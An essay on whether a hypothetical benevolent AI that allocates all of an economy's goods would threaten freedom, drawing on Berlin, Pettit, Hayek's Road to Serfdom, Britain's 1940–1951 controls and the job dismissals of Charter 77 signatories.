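# Would a Benevolent AI That Allocated Everything Threaten Freedom?

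## What an economic steward would be, and which freedoms are in question

An economic steward is a single AI system with final say over who gets an economy's goods and resources. No such system exists. The idea comes up in discussions of full automation, in which machines do almost all productive work and few people can live on wages. At present, what people earn and own determines most of what a household can have. If wages disappeared, some other rule would have to determine much of what households get, and one option is to let a capable AI system decide. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, mentions such an arrangement as one possibility among several. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay critical of centralized AI, likens it to a benevolent dictatorship.

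Long before AI, philosophers asked whether people can be free under a good ruler they cannot remove. Twentieth-century critics of central planning mostly warned that planners would lack the knowledge to run an economy, or would abuse the power to run it. Neither warning applies to a competent and well-meaning steward. The remaining question is whether people under such a steward would still lose their freedom, the room to live in different ways, or a say in who rules them.

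### What the steward decides

Nobody has built an economic steward, so we have to stipulate its powers. In an invented household, the Hales, Ruth and Tom live with their daughter and Ruth's father. The steward decides what food, clothing, medicine and machines they receive each month, and which apartment they live in. It also decides matters that the Hales rarely see, such as how each plot of land is used, how electricity and computing power are divided, and which factories and railways to build next. The choice of factories and railways determines what the steward can hand out in ten years.

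The Hales still control much of their own lives. They may say what they like, worship, study, travel, and vote for a government that handles everything except allocation. Whether that government could dismiss the steward is an open and important question. The Hales may also ask for things, turn things down and give things away. They cannot buy what the steward has not allotted, because no seller holds stock independently of the steward. For the same reason, they cannot start a venture on their own. If Ruth wants to set up a pottery, she can get the shed, the clay and the large amount of electricity for the kiln only from the steward.

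Even a very generous welfare state differs from a steward. A government that taxes and pays out money decides how much the Hales receive, but not how they spend it. They choose between a bigger apartment and more travel, firms compete for their money, and if one landlord turns them away they can try another. Ruth can save for her kiln without telling anyone why she wants it. States do provide some goods directly, such as school places and donor organs, but people can get most other things elsewhere, which they couldn't do under a steward.

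Giving a family cash does not by itself end its dependence, because an official who can stop the payments at will still has power over the family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* notes that some political theorists favor an unconditional basic income for this reason.

### Competence and good intentions

We assume the steward is competent, which sets aside the best-known objection to central planning. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no planner could collect the knowledge needed to run an economy, because it is spread among millions of people and much of it is local, fleeting or hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that advanced AI weakens this objection by turning know-how into data that can be shared and by letting one decision-maker process far more of it. In their simplest model,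 with a headquarters and two local managers, central ownership is sure to produce more if λ > 1 + 3α. Here λ is the factor by which directing the assets jointly multiplies the return on a manager's investment, and α is the share of the ordinary return that the manager could get without headquarters. They also argue that some decisions might stay local, for example when a situation is rare and has little data, or when tastes are too idiosyncratic to predict.

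The worry about freedom does not depend on who is right about that. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that centralized economic power can lead to centralized political power. In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, Acemoglu (2023) also expects even benign centralization to do economic and political harm.

We can also assume the steward means well. It takes no bribes, has no favorites and aims at the Hales' good. But good intentions don't settle what that good is, because people who reason sincerely and well go on disagreeing about what a good life is. Philosophers call this reasonable pluralism. Ruth thinks a life spent making pots is a good one, while her father thinks it a waste of a trained engineer, and the steward has to decide what to do about the kiln despite their disagreement.

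### Interference, and Berlin's two questions

Some of the vocabulary for describing the Hales' position comes from *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin 1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's inaugural lecture at Oxford. The lecture distinguishes negative liberty from positive liberty. A person's negative liberty is the area in which they can act without interference from other people. Positive liberty concerns who or what controls a person, and means being one's own master. The Hales have negative liberty, or freedom as non-interference, so far as nobody obstructs or coerces them.

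Refusing Ruth electricity would obstruct her even in Berlin's view, which does not count every inability as unfreedom. For Berlin, someone too poor to buy bread lacks freedom only if other people's arrangements caused the poverty, and whether they did depends on a theory of how the economy works. Under a steward nobody needs the theory, because people set up the arrangement that openly denies her the electricity. *Positive and Negative Liberty* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) describes an argument by G. A. Cohen and others that goes further. They pointed out that the shopkeeper or the police will stop someone who carries a jacket out of a shop without paying, so how much money people have is a good guide to how far others will stop them from doing things. An allotment would work the same way, since somebody would disconnect a kiln that Ruth wired up without one.

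A steward could therefore increase non-interference for many people. A family that can afford very little is constantly kept from using things because other people own them, and a large allotment would let it use many of them.

Berlin thought the extent of a person's liberty depends on how many options they have, but also on how hard each one is to take up, how much it matters to their plans, how far deliberate human acts open or close it, and how much society values it. A choice of forty apartments does not make up for a missing kiln if Ruth has built her plans around pottery. Berlin also wrote that blocking every door but one wrongs a person, "no matter how noble the prospect upon which it opens". But he saw that a liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects a great deal of personal liberty, and he thought it arguable that creative people and minorities had felt less pressure in Frederick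 the Great's Prussia than in many democracies. A steward that granted nearly every request would likewise interfere little with the Hales, even if they had no part in governing it.

Positive liberty concerns that missing part. In a 1962 television interview, reproduced on the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* page, Berlin explained it as the idea that the source of authority must lie in oneself or one's community. He added that people who think this way may care little how much control there is. A ruler who overrides Ruth for her own good may sometimes be justified, but Berlin feared that this idea could lead the ruler to claim that nobody is overriding her, because her "real" self has already chosen what the ruler picked. A steward's designers could easily come to make this claim, since the system would often rely on modeled welfare, an estimate of what is good for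 a person or what she would want, instead of her own choice. The estimate that Ruth would be happier with a garden may even be correct, but she still hasn't chosen one.

The family's contentment would not settle whether they are free either. If freedom meant getting what one wants, a steward could make people freer by teaching them to want less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on liberty, the philosopher John Christman ties positive freedom to how people's desires form. On his view, Ruth is unfree if manipulation or ignorance led her to drop pottery, but free if she dropped it after weighing real alternatives.

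### Domination

People have freedom as non-domination when nobody holds unchecked power to interfere with them, even power that is never used. Philip Pettit is the leading philosopher of this view, which its defenders call republican. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) sets out his three-part test, on which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices that the other is in a position to make. Pettit compares options to doors, and wants them to be open with "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less with impunity. The steward could block nearly everything the Hales might do with material things, so on the republican view they would be unfree even if it were kind, just as a slave with a kind master is still unfree.

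People can also have hardly any choice even when nobody is their master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on republicanism describes a hypothetical community like this, which regulates life down to the tiniest detail but always by public and non-arbitrary rules. Similarly, if a court held the steward to a fixed ration book, the steward would dominate the Hales less but might leave them less choice than before.

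Republicans disagree about what counts as a sufficient check. Some are satisfied if effective, publicly known rules reliably control the power, while others want the people affected by the power to control it. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice. Bob can then refuse her, but he is following her instructions when he does. The steward would resemble Bob only if the Hales and their fellow citizens had given it its instructions and could change them.

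Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose argument Hamilton reports, think that rule by algorithm could reduce domination, because algorithms have no will, moods or pride and leave less to officials' discretion. But in their example of a bank that uses an algorithm to grant loans, citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials, so that customers can challenge decisions and the algorithm does not simply carry out its creators' will. Their argument is a serious one for a loan formula but weaker for a steward, which would weigh Ruth's reasons against its own view of her good and would look much more like an agent with a will.

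Defenders of negative liberty, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, raise a more troublesome objection. They think unchecked power matters only because it makes interference more probable. If the steward is reliably benevolent, that probability is tiny and the Hales have lost almost no freedom. Republicans answer that a low probability isn't enough, because freedom requires that nobody be able to interfere with impunity. Their critics reply that this standard is too demanding, since some group of people could always combine against anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on liberty treats the dispute as unresolved. The dispute matters unusually much here because assuming the steward has good intentions removes most of the risk of interference but leaves its power to interfere unchanged.

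### What the Hales can do, and whether they can leave

Substantive freedom is what a person is actually able to do and be, given her resources and circumstances. The economist Amartya Sen did the most to develop this idea, which he called capabilities. A steward might do very well by this measure. Ruth's father gets a new hip, the daughter gets a patient tutor, and both parents have time. Substantive freedom can seem close to non-interference because, according to the chapter *Liberty*, one can restate the absence of whatever prevents a person's goals as the capacity to do what she wants. Berlin resisted moves of this kind. He agreed that a destitute peasant needs clothes or medicine before personal liberty, but he insisted that people who give up liberty for welfare make a sacrifice, and that calling the gain another sort of freedom hides that sacrifice. Whether or not we call the hip a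 gain in freedom, we should assess it separately from the kiln.

Exit is the ability to leave an arrangement for another that one can live on. An open border does not give the Hales an exit if the steward also controls all the farmland on the other side. The economist Albert Hirschman contrasted exit with voice, meaning attempts to change a group from within. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* page describes the lack of both as a sign of oppression. Exit also depends on how many people the alternative can support. Cohen observed that any one worker may be free to escape the working class by starting a business, but only because most of the others do not manage it. Similarly, if the land outside the steward's control could feed only five hundred households, any single family would have an exit, but the population as a whole would not.

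### Who decides, and by what right

Consumer sovereignty is the principle that people's own choices determine what they receive and what producers make. The economist William Hutt coined the term in the 1930s. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*, explains that for Hutt, consumers are sovereign as long as they have not handed political institutions the power they exercise by choosing whether to demand goods. Hutt based the principle on liberty and thought people should tolerate tastes they disapproved of, as he did. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, also finds that Hutt paid little attention to consumer welfare and cared mainly about the exercise of power in a free society.

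Suppose the steward predicts the Hales' tastes so well that the monthly delivery matches, item for item, what they would have bought. They are as well fed and clothed as they would be in a market. But if the steward stopped following their wishes, they would have no spending to withhold from it.

Markets also fall short of the ideal of consumer sovereignty. Hutt compared purchases with votes, but he set aside unequal wealth, which gives some people many more votes than others. A steward could issue equal credits to every adult and have its factories produce what people buy with them. It would still have final say over the whole system and would dominate the Hales as much as before, but they might have more consumer sovereignty than many poor families have now.

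Legitimacy is the right to rule, not the ability to rule well. The steward's reasons for turning down the kiln may be excellent, but Ruth can still ask why its judgment should bind her. Republican writers base part of their answer on procedure. They say decision-makers must give reasons that the public can examine, everybody must have an equal opportunity to object, and an impartial body must hear the objections. Two stewards could send the Hales identical parcels and still differ in legitimacy if voters chose one and can recall it, while a company switched on the other.

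### Six questions to ask of any case

No economic steward has ever existed, but arrangements such as wartime rationing, collective farms and oil states that support their citizens share some of its features. Asking the same questions about each one makes it easier to judge how much it implies for the Hales.

1. Is there one allocator? Where there are several, a family that one of them refuses can turn to another.
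2. Is it competent? If people went hungry because planners blundered, their hunger is poor evidence against a steward that does not blunder.
3. Is it benevolent? The same caution applies to cruelty and favoritism, although a case of abuse can still reveal how much power the arrangement gave to whoever ran it.
4. Can people leave? They need somewhere else that they could live on, with room for more than a few of them.
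5. Can they remove it? A legal right of removal counts for little if everyone who might organize the attempt depends on the allocator for food and a roof.
6. Are goods abundant? When electricity is short, refusing Ruth's kiln may keep a hospital running. When there is plenty, the steward needs some other reason, and that reason is more likely to be a view about how she ought to live.

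## Britain's planned economy, 1940–1951, and the Road to Serfdom argument

During the Second World War, the British government decided what many factories made, limited how much families could buy of many goods, and told some people where to work. The Labour government elected in 1945 kept many of these controls in peacetime and brought several industries into public ownership. The people in charge were fairly able and mostly meant well, which makes these years a useful but partial comparison. Unlike an AI steward, though, they shared the economy with many private employers and sellers, had to allocate scarce goods, and could be voted out.

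The best-known argument that economic planning destroys freedom, Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), also came from Britain in these years. It addressed British readers who hoped to continue wartime planning in peacetime. The Labour Party's conference had voted for that in May 1942, as Bruce Caldwell recounts in his introduction to the 2007 edition. Many of these readers also valued freedom. According to the economist Daniel J. Smith, who studied the socialists Hayek had in mind, many of them thought capitalism would inevitably concentrate industry in a few hands, and wanted public control to protect democracy.

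### From an agreed plan to control of every purpose

Hayek argues that anyone who directs all of a country's resources must choose between, say, more milk for children and better wages for farm workers. Phrases such as "the general welfare" don't settle the choice, because welfare can't be measured on a single scale. The planner needs a single ranking of everyone's needs, which Hayek calls a complete ethical code.

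Hayek argues that no shared moral code exists for weighing everyone's needs against one another. People in a free society have never had to agree on most of these choices, so they hold conflicting views or none. He also argues that no mind could survey and weigh everyone's needs. He concludes that people should follow their own values within set limits, and act together only where they agree. He compares a nation that votes for planning without agreeing on its aims to a group that commits itself to a journey without agreeing where to go.

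Parliament cannot settle on a plan by voting. Hayek points out that every member may prefer some plan to none and yet no plan may have a majority. Suppose three members each favor a different plan, and each would rather have no plan than either of the other two. Every plan then loses to "no plan" by two votes to one. Members cannot amend a plan clause by clause either, because its parts depend on one another, so they hand the work to experts. Hayek thinks the experts then decide much more than technical detail, because only they know which aims conflict and so they choose between them. Parliament can only accept or reject the resulting plan as a whole.

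The experts cannot make these choices by general rules. Under the rule of law, as *The Road to Serfdom* defines it, a government follows rules it has announced beforehand, so that people can foresee what it will do and plan around it. Under the Highway Code, for example, drivers follow set rules on the road but choose where to go. A planner who decides how many pigs farmers should raise, or which coal mines should stay open, has to consider current circumstances and weigh some people's interests against others'. Hayek objects partly because people cannot plan around an authority they cannot predict. He also thinks that an authority that knows exactly whom each decision will help cannot be impartial, because it is choosing between those people.

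Many planners of the time promised to direct "only" economic matters. Hayek replies that, misers aside, nobody has purely economic ends. People want money for other things, and whoever controls the means to all those things decides which ones people can pursue. In a market, a person who loses income can choose what to give up. Under a planner, people would have to declare what they wanted resources for and get approval, as Ruth must for her kiln. Letting people spend their incomes freely would not help much, because the planner would still decide what there was to buy. A customer refused by one seller today can try another, but the planner would be what Hayek calls "the most powerful monopolist conceivable".

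Hayek thought that a country as rich as Britain could guarantee everyone enough food, shelter and clothing to stay healthy, and could help organize insurance against sickness and accidents, without endangering freedom. But he opposed guaranteeing people the particular income they were thought to deserve, because some authority would then have to judge what each person deserved. That authority could no longer let people choose their jobs, since pay would no longer steer them to where others needed their work.

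### Why Hayek expected the worst people to rise

Hayek knew that readers would ask why decent people could not run such a system. He saw nothing dishonorable in approving of "a dictatorship of the good", but he thought worse people would come to power. A planner needs the backing of a large group with uniform views. Hayek thought that educated people differ more in their values, so the largest such group would have low standards. A leader could enlarge it with people who accept any creed they hear often enough, and could most easily hold it together by giving it an enemy. Once in power, the regime would need people to do cruel and deceitful work. Scrupulous people would avoid that work, and those willing to do it would be promoted.

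This is the weakest part of the book. Hayek calls the link between education and disagreement "probably true", and takes most of his evidence from Germany, Italy and Russia. According to Caldwell, the economist Frank Knight, who assessed the manuscript for its American publisher, objected that German history was much more complicated than Hayek made it seem.

In the same chapter, Hayek claims that a democratic politician who sets out to plan the economy will soon have to assume dictatorial powers or abandon the plans. Britain's experience offers a test of this claim.

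### Britain under the controls

In May 1940 Parliament gave the government sweeping powers over people and property, including the power to direct workers to jobs. The war provided an aim that nearly everyone shared, which Hayek thought a peacetime plan lacked. But this aim did not settle who should do which job. From December 1943 the Ministry of Labour chose some conscripts for the coal mines by lottery, drawing digits and taking the men whose registration numbers ended in them. The lottery was impartial in Hayek's sense, since he compared impartial decisions to tossing a coin.

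After the war the shared aim was gone, but many of the controls remained. The government rationed bread from July 1946 to July 1948, which it had never done during the war. Manual workers received more than office workers, so officials were ranking people's needs, as Hayek said they would have to. But they published the ranking, and anyone could look up what they would get. Paper quotas had worked in a similar way during the war. Hayek's British publisher sold out the second printing of *The Road to Serfdom* in 1944 and had to wait until July for a new quota, but officials did not decide whether an attack on planning deserved the paper.

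Petrol allocation came closer to what Hayek feared. Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1948) records a member of Parliament asking in March 1948 whether the allocation of petrol determined if a private hire car could operate, and how the minister calculated that the public did not need another one. The minister replied that taxis with a local license generally got their petrol, but he gave no such assurance about private hire cars. Taxi drivers therefore had something like a rule to rely on. Someone who wanted to start a hire-car business was in Ruth's position, because an official controlled the petrol the business needed.

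Labour also nationalized the Bank of England, coal, the railways, electricity, gas and, in 1951, iron and steel. By Caldwell's figure, this came to only about 20 percent of British industry at its peak, so most people could still work for someone other than the state.

The elections of 1950 and 1951 tested Hayek's fear that planning would undermine democracy. He thought planning tended toward a system in which the ruler faces a popular vote from time to time but has the power to make sure of winning it. He had also quoted Harold Laski, a political scientist who later chaired the Labour Party, asking in 1932 whether a Labour government could risk letting the next election undo its measures. In February 1950 Labour's majority fell to five seats, and in October 1951 Labour lost to the Conservatives despite winning more votes. Labour had lifted many controls while in office, ending clothes rationing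 in 1949 and petrol rationing in 1950. The Conservatives began selling the steel industry back to private owners and ended food rationing in 1954.

Britain took the second of Hayek's two alternatives and gave up much of its planning. His critics could also cite this outcome as support. A contributor to The Spectator (July 1944) conceded that Hayek's logic might be right, but thought the British disliked carrying premises to their logical conclusions and could therefore stop partway. Britain's record doesn't establish whether the country stopped planning because planning conflicted with freedom or because people were tired of queues. It does show that well-meaning planners can give up large powers, at least while most of the economy is outside their control.

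### The power to direct workers

The Control of Engagement Order of 1947 went furthest toward compulsion in peacetime. It made most workers find jobs through the state's employment exchanges, and a wartime regulation backed it by letting the Minister of Labour order people into essential work. Rhys Davies, a Labour member who moved to annul the order, reminded the House that he had warned that peacetime military conscription would lead to industrial compulsion (Hansard, *Control of Engagement Order*). He also doubted the promise that the order would end in December 1948. In a debate that month (Hansard, 1948), another member congratulated him on his gift of prophecy, and the order stayed in force until March 1950.

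The minister, George Isaacs, hardly used the power. By the end of 1947 he had directed twelve men and three women to jobs, according to Hansard (1948). By the end of September 1948 the total was 29, while the exchanges had filled 4,519,000 vacancies, according to another answer in Hansard (1948). That is one direction for about every 156,000 vacancies. The final count in Hansard (1950) was still 29, so he directed nobody to a new job in the order's last seventeen months. He more often told people to stay in their jobs. By September 1948 he had given 467 such directions to miners and farm workers, according to Hansard (1948), and the final count was 668.

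Hayek discussed the order in his foreword to the 1956 American paperback. Early in 1947 the government had declared that people in a democracy would not, in normal times, give up their freedom of choice to the state. Six months later it brought back the power to conscript labor. Hayek wrote, mistakenly, that the government never used this power. He thought this hardly mattered, because few people wait to be coerced when they know the authorities can coerce them.

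Republicans would object to the power itself, whether or not anyone obeyed in advance. Hayek's claim is about behavior, and the figures in Hansard cannot settle it. Some of the 4.5 million may have accepted a job they would otherwise have refused, perhaps especially among the 551,000 who filled vacancies the exchanges treated as first preference. Others wanted the jobs anyway. One would need to know how many people turned down an exchange's suggestion, and what happened to them next, to tell the two groups apart.

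### Three replies from the 1940s

The British social scientist Barbara Wootton answered Hayek in *Freedom under Planning* (1945), a book he called courteous and frank. According to *The Bookshelf*, a 1946 review in The Harvard Crimson, she defined freedom as the ability to do what you want, and planning as a public authority's conscious choice of economic priorities. These definitions make the conflict between planning and freedom look smaller, since a ration that feeds a poor family properly adds to its freedom. Hayek had already objected that freedom in this sense is just another name for power or wealth. The two were therefore partly arguing about different ideas of freedom, his closer to non-interference and hers to substantive freedom.

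Wootton's practical point doesn't depend on the definitions. She looked for areas where planning need not curtail freedom, and an authority that sets priorities for steel or housing may leave religion, speech and most purchases alone. Britain's experience after the war supports her point to a considerable extent. The reviewer thought the clearest conflict was over wages, because a government that plans production has to plan wages too, and unions then cannot bargain freely over them. Her argument applies less well to an authority that sets every priority, which would decide how much building land and paper went to churches and newspapers even if it had no wish to influence what they said.

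The political scientist Herman Finer was much angrier. In *Road to Reaction* (1945) he called Hayek's book a sinister attack on democracy and accused Hayek of contempt for ordinary voters. His serious objection was that Hayek would use constitutional limits to stop a majority that wanted to plan. Hayek held that power is arbitrary unless something limits it, and that winning an election alone does not limit it. Britain's record partly supports both men. The 1951 election removed a government that no longer had enough support, which is the kind of control Finer trusted. But a general election does very little for one person who wants petrol for a hire car, and a published rule would have helped that person more.

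John Maynard Keynes, the most influential economist of the time, was much friendlier to the book. In a letter to Hayek on June 28, 1944, he agreed with virtually all of it morally and philosophically, but complained that Hayek admitted a line had to be drawn somewhere without explaining where. *Hayek versus Keynes* (Skidelsky, 2006) treats the letter as part of a reconciliation between the two, who had already found that they agreed on the economics of scarcity but not on when it applied.

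Keynes then drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Hayek's. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Keynes on planning, coda* (2011), he wrote that Britain almost certainly wanted more planning, and that moderate planning would be safe if those carrying it out had the right moral outlook. He thought a community that "thinks and feels rightly" could safely do things that would lead to hell if done by people who thought and felt wrongly. A post on Econlib (2014) objects that this replaces the question of where to limit the state with how to put the best people in charge, and so allows unlimited government as long as the best people run it.

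Keynes's reply is strongest for a benevolent steward, whose good intentions are assumed. But Keynes wanted as many people as possible, followers as well as leaders, to share Hayek's moral position. Ruth and her father might both share it and still disagree about her pottery, so shared morals do not provide the ranking of aims that a plan needs. Keynes also spoke only of moderate planning, which needs a much less complete ranking.

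### What Hayek had predicted

Hayek admitted in 1956 that six years of Labour government had produced nothing like a totalitarian state. But he thought critics who took this as a refutation had missed one of his main points, that the most important effect of extensive government control is a slow change in a people's character, over perhaps one or two generations. *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) describes such a change in Germany, where people came to value a secure official post above independence. Hayek thought voters could still prevent the worst if they removed the party responsible and recognized the danger in time.

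This defense makes the argument hard to test. Seventy-five years after 1951, the British still vote their governments out, which counts against a lasting loss of spirit. But Britain dropped much of the planning that Hayek expected to cause the loss, so its history does not show what two generations of planning would have done. Hayek also gave no way to measure the change, so almost any outcome short of dictatorship could fit his account.

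A longer dispute concerns whether Hayek had called serfdom inevitable. Evan Durbin, a socialist economist who taught alongside him in London, read him as claiming that any attempt at planning must end in serfdom. Paul Samuelson's economics textbook presented a similar reading as a curve showing political freedom falling along with economic freedom. Hayek complained to Samuelson of a "malicious distortion" and pointed out that he had denied inevitability at the start of the book. Caldwell sides with Hayek on this, and reads the book partly as a warning and partly as a logical argument that full central planning requires methods most socialists would reject. If it is a logical argument, Britain never tested it, because Britain never came close to full planning. The proper test would be to look for countries that took over all production and stayed free, and economists have since made statistical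 comparisons of roughly this kind.

Caldwell's reading fits much of the text, but Hayek sometimes claimed more. He wrote that once the state controls more than a certain share of resources, it indirectly controls almost everything, citing Germany in 1928, where public authorities controlled 53 percent of national income. Several Western European governments now spend about half of national income, and their citizens still change jobs, start firms and vote governments out. Much of that spending reaches people as cash, which they use as they like. So the share of income that passes through the state is a poor measure of its control over people's lives. The Hales would lose more freedom under a smaller budget that came with conditions on every purchase.

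### What a benevolent steward would change

Of Hayek's arguments, the claim that the worst people rise to power depends most on rulers being human. An AI steward has no party to recruit and no ranks through which ruthless people could rise. People might still fight over who gets to build or instruct it, and Hayek's account of who wins such fights could apply to them. But if we assume the steward is benevolent and stays so, his reason for expecting cruelty from the planner itself no longer holds. Full automation also removes a reason for coercion. Britain's government wanted power over workers because it was short of miners and farmhands, and a steward whose machines did that work would have no reason to force people to do it.

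Hayek's claim that no mind could survey everyone's needs is also much weaker when applied to an AI, because he based it on the limits of human imagination. A capable AI might know what each of the Hales wants and what everyone else would have to give up to provide it. It could also show Parliament a thousand workable plans and their consequences, so experts would no longer be the only ones who knew the alternatives.

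The steward still could not find an agreed ranking where none exists. If Ruth's neighbors want a quiet wood on the land where she wants a pottery, the steward could know their wishes completely and still not know whose should count for more. The philosopher John Rawls later built a theory of politics around such lasting disagreement. Equal credits would let each household rank its own wants, but the steward would still have to decide how to use shared land, how much to save for people not yet born, and whether the credits should be equal. The three members of Parliament, each with a different plan, would be no closer to a majority on these questions.

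An AI with discretion could be much more predictable than a ministry, because Ruth could ask it in advance whether it would supply a kiln and rely on the answer. That would meet Hayek's complaint that people cannot plan around an authority that decides case by case. But his complaint about impartiality would apply more strongly. He thought a lawmaker could be impartial only by not knowing which people a rule would help, and a competent steward would nearly always know. It could bind itself to simple published rules, as Britain did with bread, but it would then have to ignore much of what it knew about each family, and tailoring decisions to each family is a large part of a competent steward's value.

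Hayek's argument about the control of all means applies almost unchanged to a benevolent planner, because it depends on the planner being the only supplier and not on the planner's motives. Abundance might weaken the argument. Hayek dismissed talk of "potential plenty" as dishonest or ignorant, but he agreed that real plenty would remove the need to choose. Automation could make bread and clothing plentiful, but hardly a particular plot of land. For whatever stayed scarce, Ruth would have to tell the steward what she wanted it for, and she would have no other supplier if it disapproved.

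## Dissidents who lost their livelihoods in Czechoslovakia and Venezuela

Hayek worried about a planner who is everyone's only supplier. Such a planner has power over its critics, because they still need food and housing. A government that controls every job can deter opposition without arresting anyone, because its critics would lose their income. Communist Czechoslovakia in the 1970s and Hugo Chávez's Venezuela in the 2000s both took work away from people for signing a document. These cases show what a ruler can do with control of jobs, though not how a well-meaning steward would behave, since neither government was benevolent toward its critics. The Czechoslovak state was almost the only employer, while the Venezuelan state employed about one worker in six, so comparing them helps show how much private employers protect a dissident.

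### Why dissent needs an income

The best-known description of this power comes from Leon Trotsky, a communist who had helped lead the Russian Revolution. Writing in exile, he described how Stalin treated the party members expelled in late 1935 and early 1936. The police arrested the most active ones, and Stalin used the newspaper Pravda to advise local officials not to give the others work. Trotsky (1936) pointed out that this meant slow starvation in a country where the state was the sole employer. He wrote that the old rule that people who don't work don't eat had been replaced by "who does not obey shall not eat". Hayek quoted the remark about starvation in *The Road to Serfdom*. The economist Bryan Caplan noted on Econlib (2009) that libertarians have often repeated it without realizing it was Trotsky's. Caplan thinks Trotsky objected only because the victims were fellow communists.

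Trotsky still wanted the state to own the factories, but he wanted that state to be democratic. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) called the hope of combining democracy with state ownership a delusion. He reasoned that a free socialist country would have to let people campaign for capitalism, just as free capitalist countries let people campaign for socialism. But campaigners must earn a living, and under socialism the authorities control every job. The authorities could choose to employ their critics, but Friedman thought this would take great self-denial. Even the United States had struggled after the Second World War with federal employees whose loyalty officials doubted.

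The campaigner also needs money for meetings and pamphlets. In a capitalist country she can ask many rich people, and a few of them are enough to fund almost any cause. Friedman's examples include Friedrich Engels, who supported Karl Marx. A publisher may also print a book he disagrees with because he expects it to sell. Under socialism, Friedman argued, only high officials would have large sums, and they would be unlikely to pay for a campaign against their own system. Even a campaigner with money would have to persuade a government factory to sell her paper, a government press to print on it and a government agency to rent her a hall. In the America of Friedman's day, paper suppliers sold as willingly to the communist *Daily Worker* as to *The Wall Street Journal*.

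State monopolies can restrict speech in democracies too. Friedman's example is Winston Churchill. The BBC, then Britain's only broadcaster, considered him too controversial to warn the country about Hitler on the radio. Friedman exaggerates when he says the BBC kept Churchill off the air from 1933 until the war, since Churchill broadcast in 1934. Churchill could also write for newspapers, which the BBC did not control.

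Friedman's argument is part of the Hayek-Friedman hypothesis that political freedom cannot last without economic freedom or private ownership. Every politically free society he knew of had organized most of its economy through something like a market. Researchers have since tested this claim with statistics from many countries. Friedman accepted that private enterprise was not enough to make a society free, since Fascist Italy and Fascist Spain had it. He did not call freedom under socialism impossible, but he complained that socialists who valued freedom had never worked out which institutions would protect it.

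### Twenty employers or one

A dissident is more likely to find work when there are many employers, even if most would refuse her. Suppose she applies to 20 employers, and each refuses her with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, the probability that all of them refuse is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, so she will probably find a job. If there is only one employer, and it is just as hostile, the probability that she finds no job is 0.9.

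This protection depends on the number of separate decisions, not the number of firms. If fifteen of the twenty follow a shared blacklist, they make one decision between them, which leaves six separate decisions and raises the probability that everyone refuses her to 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. If all twenty follow it, the probability returns to 0.9, the same as with a sole employer. A government that owns no firms can still bring this about by making employers afraid to hire her.

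The protection also shrinks when employers are more hostile. If each of the twenty refuses a dissident with probability 0.99, all of them refuse her about 82 percent of the time, even without a blacklist. She is slightly safer with a sole employer that refuses one dissident in ten than with twenty that each refuse nine in ten. Having many employers therefore protects her better only if a sole employer would be about as hostile as they are. The calculation also counts any job as a success, including one far below her skills, and bad jobs were a large part of the punishment in both Czechoslovakia and Venezuela.

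### Charter 77

In January 1977 a group of Czechoslovak citizens asked their government, in a manifesto called Charter 77, to respect the human rights it had accepted in its own laws and in international agreements. More than 1,000 people had signed it by 1982, according to *Human Rights in Czechoslovakia* (1982) by the US Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe.

The dismissals began almost at once. *Activists sacked* (1977), a Reuters report printed in the New Zealand newspaper The Press in March, reported that at least ten signatories had lost their jobs in recent weeks and that ten others had received notice in January. On May 30 supporters of the Charter sent the national parliament a longer account, covering 81 cases up to the end of April. *Political Unemployment Must be Stopped!* (1978), a dossier for British trade unionists by the Committee to Defend Czechoslovak Socialists,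 includes an English translation. Employers had dismissed 19 people on the spot and given notice to 23 more. Six had agreed to leave under pressure, five had lost new jobs during the trial month, and at least nine had accepted lower or worse-paid work. The remaining cases included people who could not find a new job.

Many of these people already had humble jobs, because the authorities had punished hundreds of thousands for their politics after the Soviet-led invasion of 1968. One manager found it unjustifiable to keep employing a signatory as an unskilled laborer on the Prague metro. A window cleaner's employer wrote that it had been told to dismiss him. The philosopher Milan Machovec earned his living as a church organist until officials told him that organists, like priests, needed the state's consent. A shop in the town of Verneřice had to close after its assistant lost her job, because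 nobody was left to serve customers.

Self-employed people could lose their livelihoods too. Josef Císařovský, a painter who also made wrought-iron sculptures, had contracts through a state arts commission and sold his work in the shops of a monopoly. After he signed, the commission canceled his contracts and refused to accept any more of his work for sale. He still had his skill and tools, but he had lost his means of reaching customers. Ruth would be in a similar position if she already had her kiln and the steward stopped supplying clay.

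Employers also punished people who merely supported the signatories. Two teachers and a driver lost their jobs for refusing to vote for workplace resolutions condemning the Charter. When a record company dismissed the music critic Ivan Medek, 25 colleagues protested in writing. The company then dismissed three of them and demoted four, and others withdrew their names under threat.

The Charter's own supporters collected these cases, and they admitted that the list was incomplete and that documents from outside Prague were hard to get. Nobody can work out from the list what share of signatories lost their jobs. But there is strong evidence that employers dismissed people for signing, since several employers said so in the dismissal letters.

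Trotsky's prediction of starvation was too simple for Czechoslovakia in 1977. The dossier lists scholars and journalists working as drivers, cleaners and night watchmen, though it also lists many people with no work at all. The letter to parliament described something closer to control, in which the authorities gave these people jobs only where and when it suited the state. The letter called this a system of forced labor and said that, for some, the only way out was to leave the country. But even a single employer acts through many people, and a few members of workplace councils voted against the dismissals or abstained.

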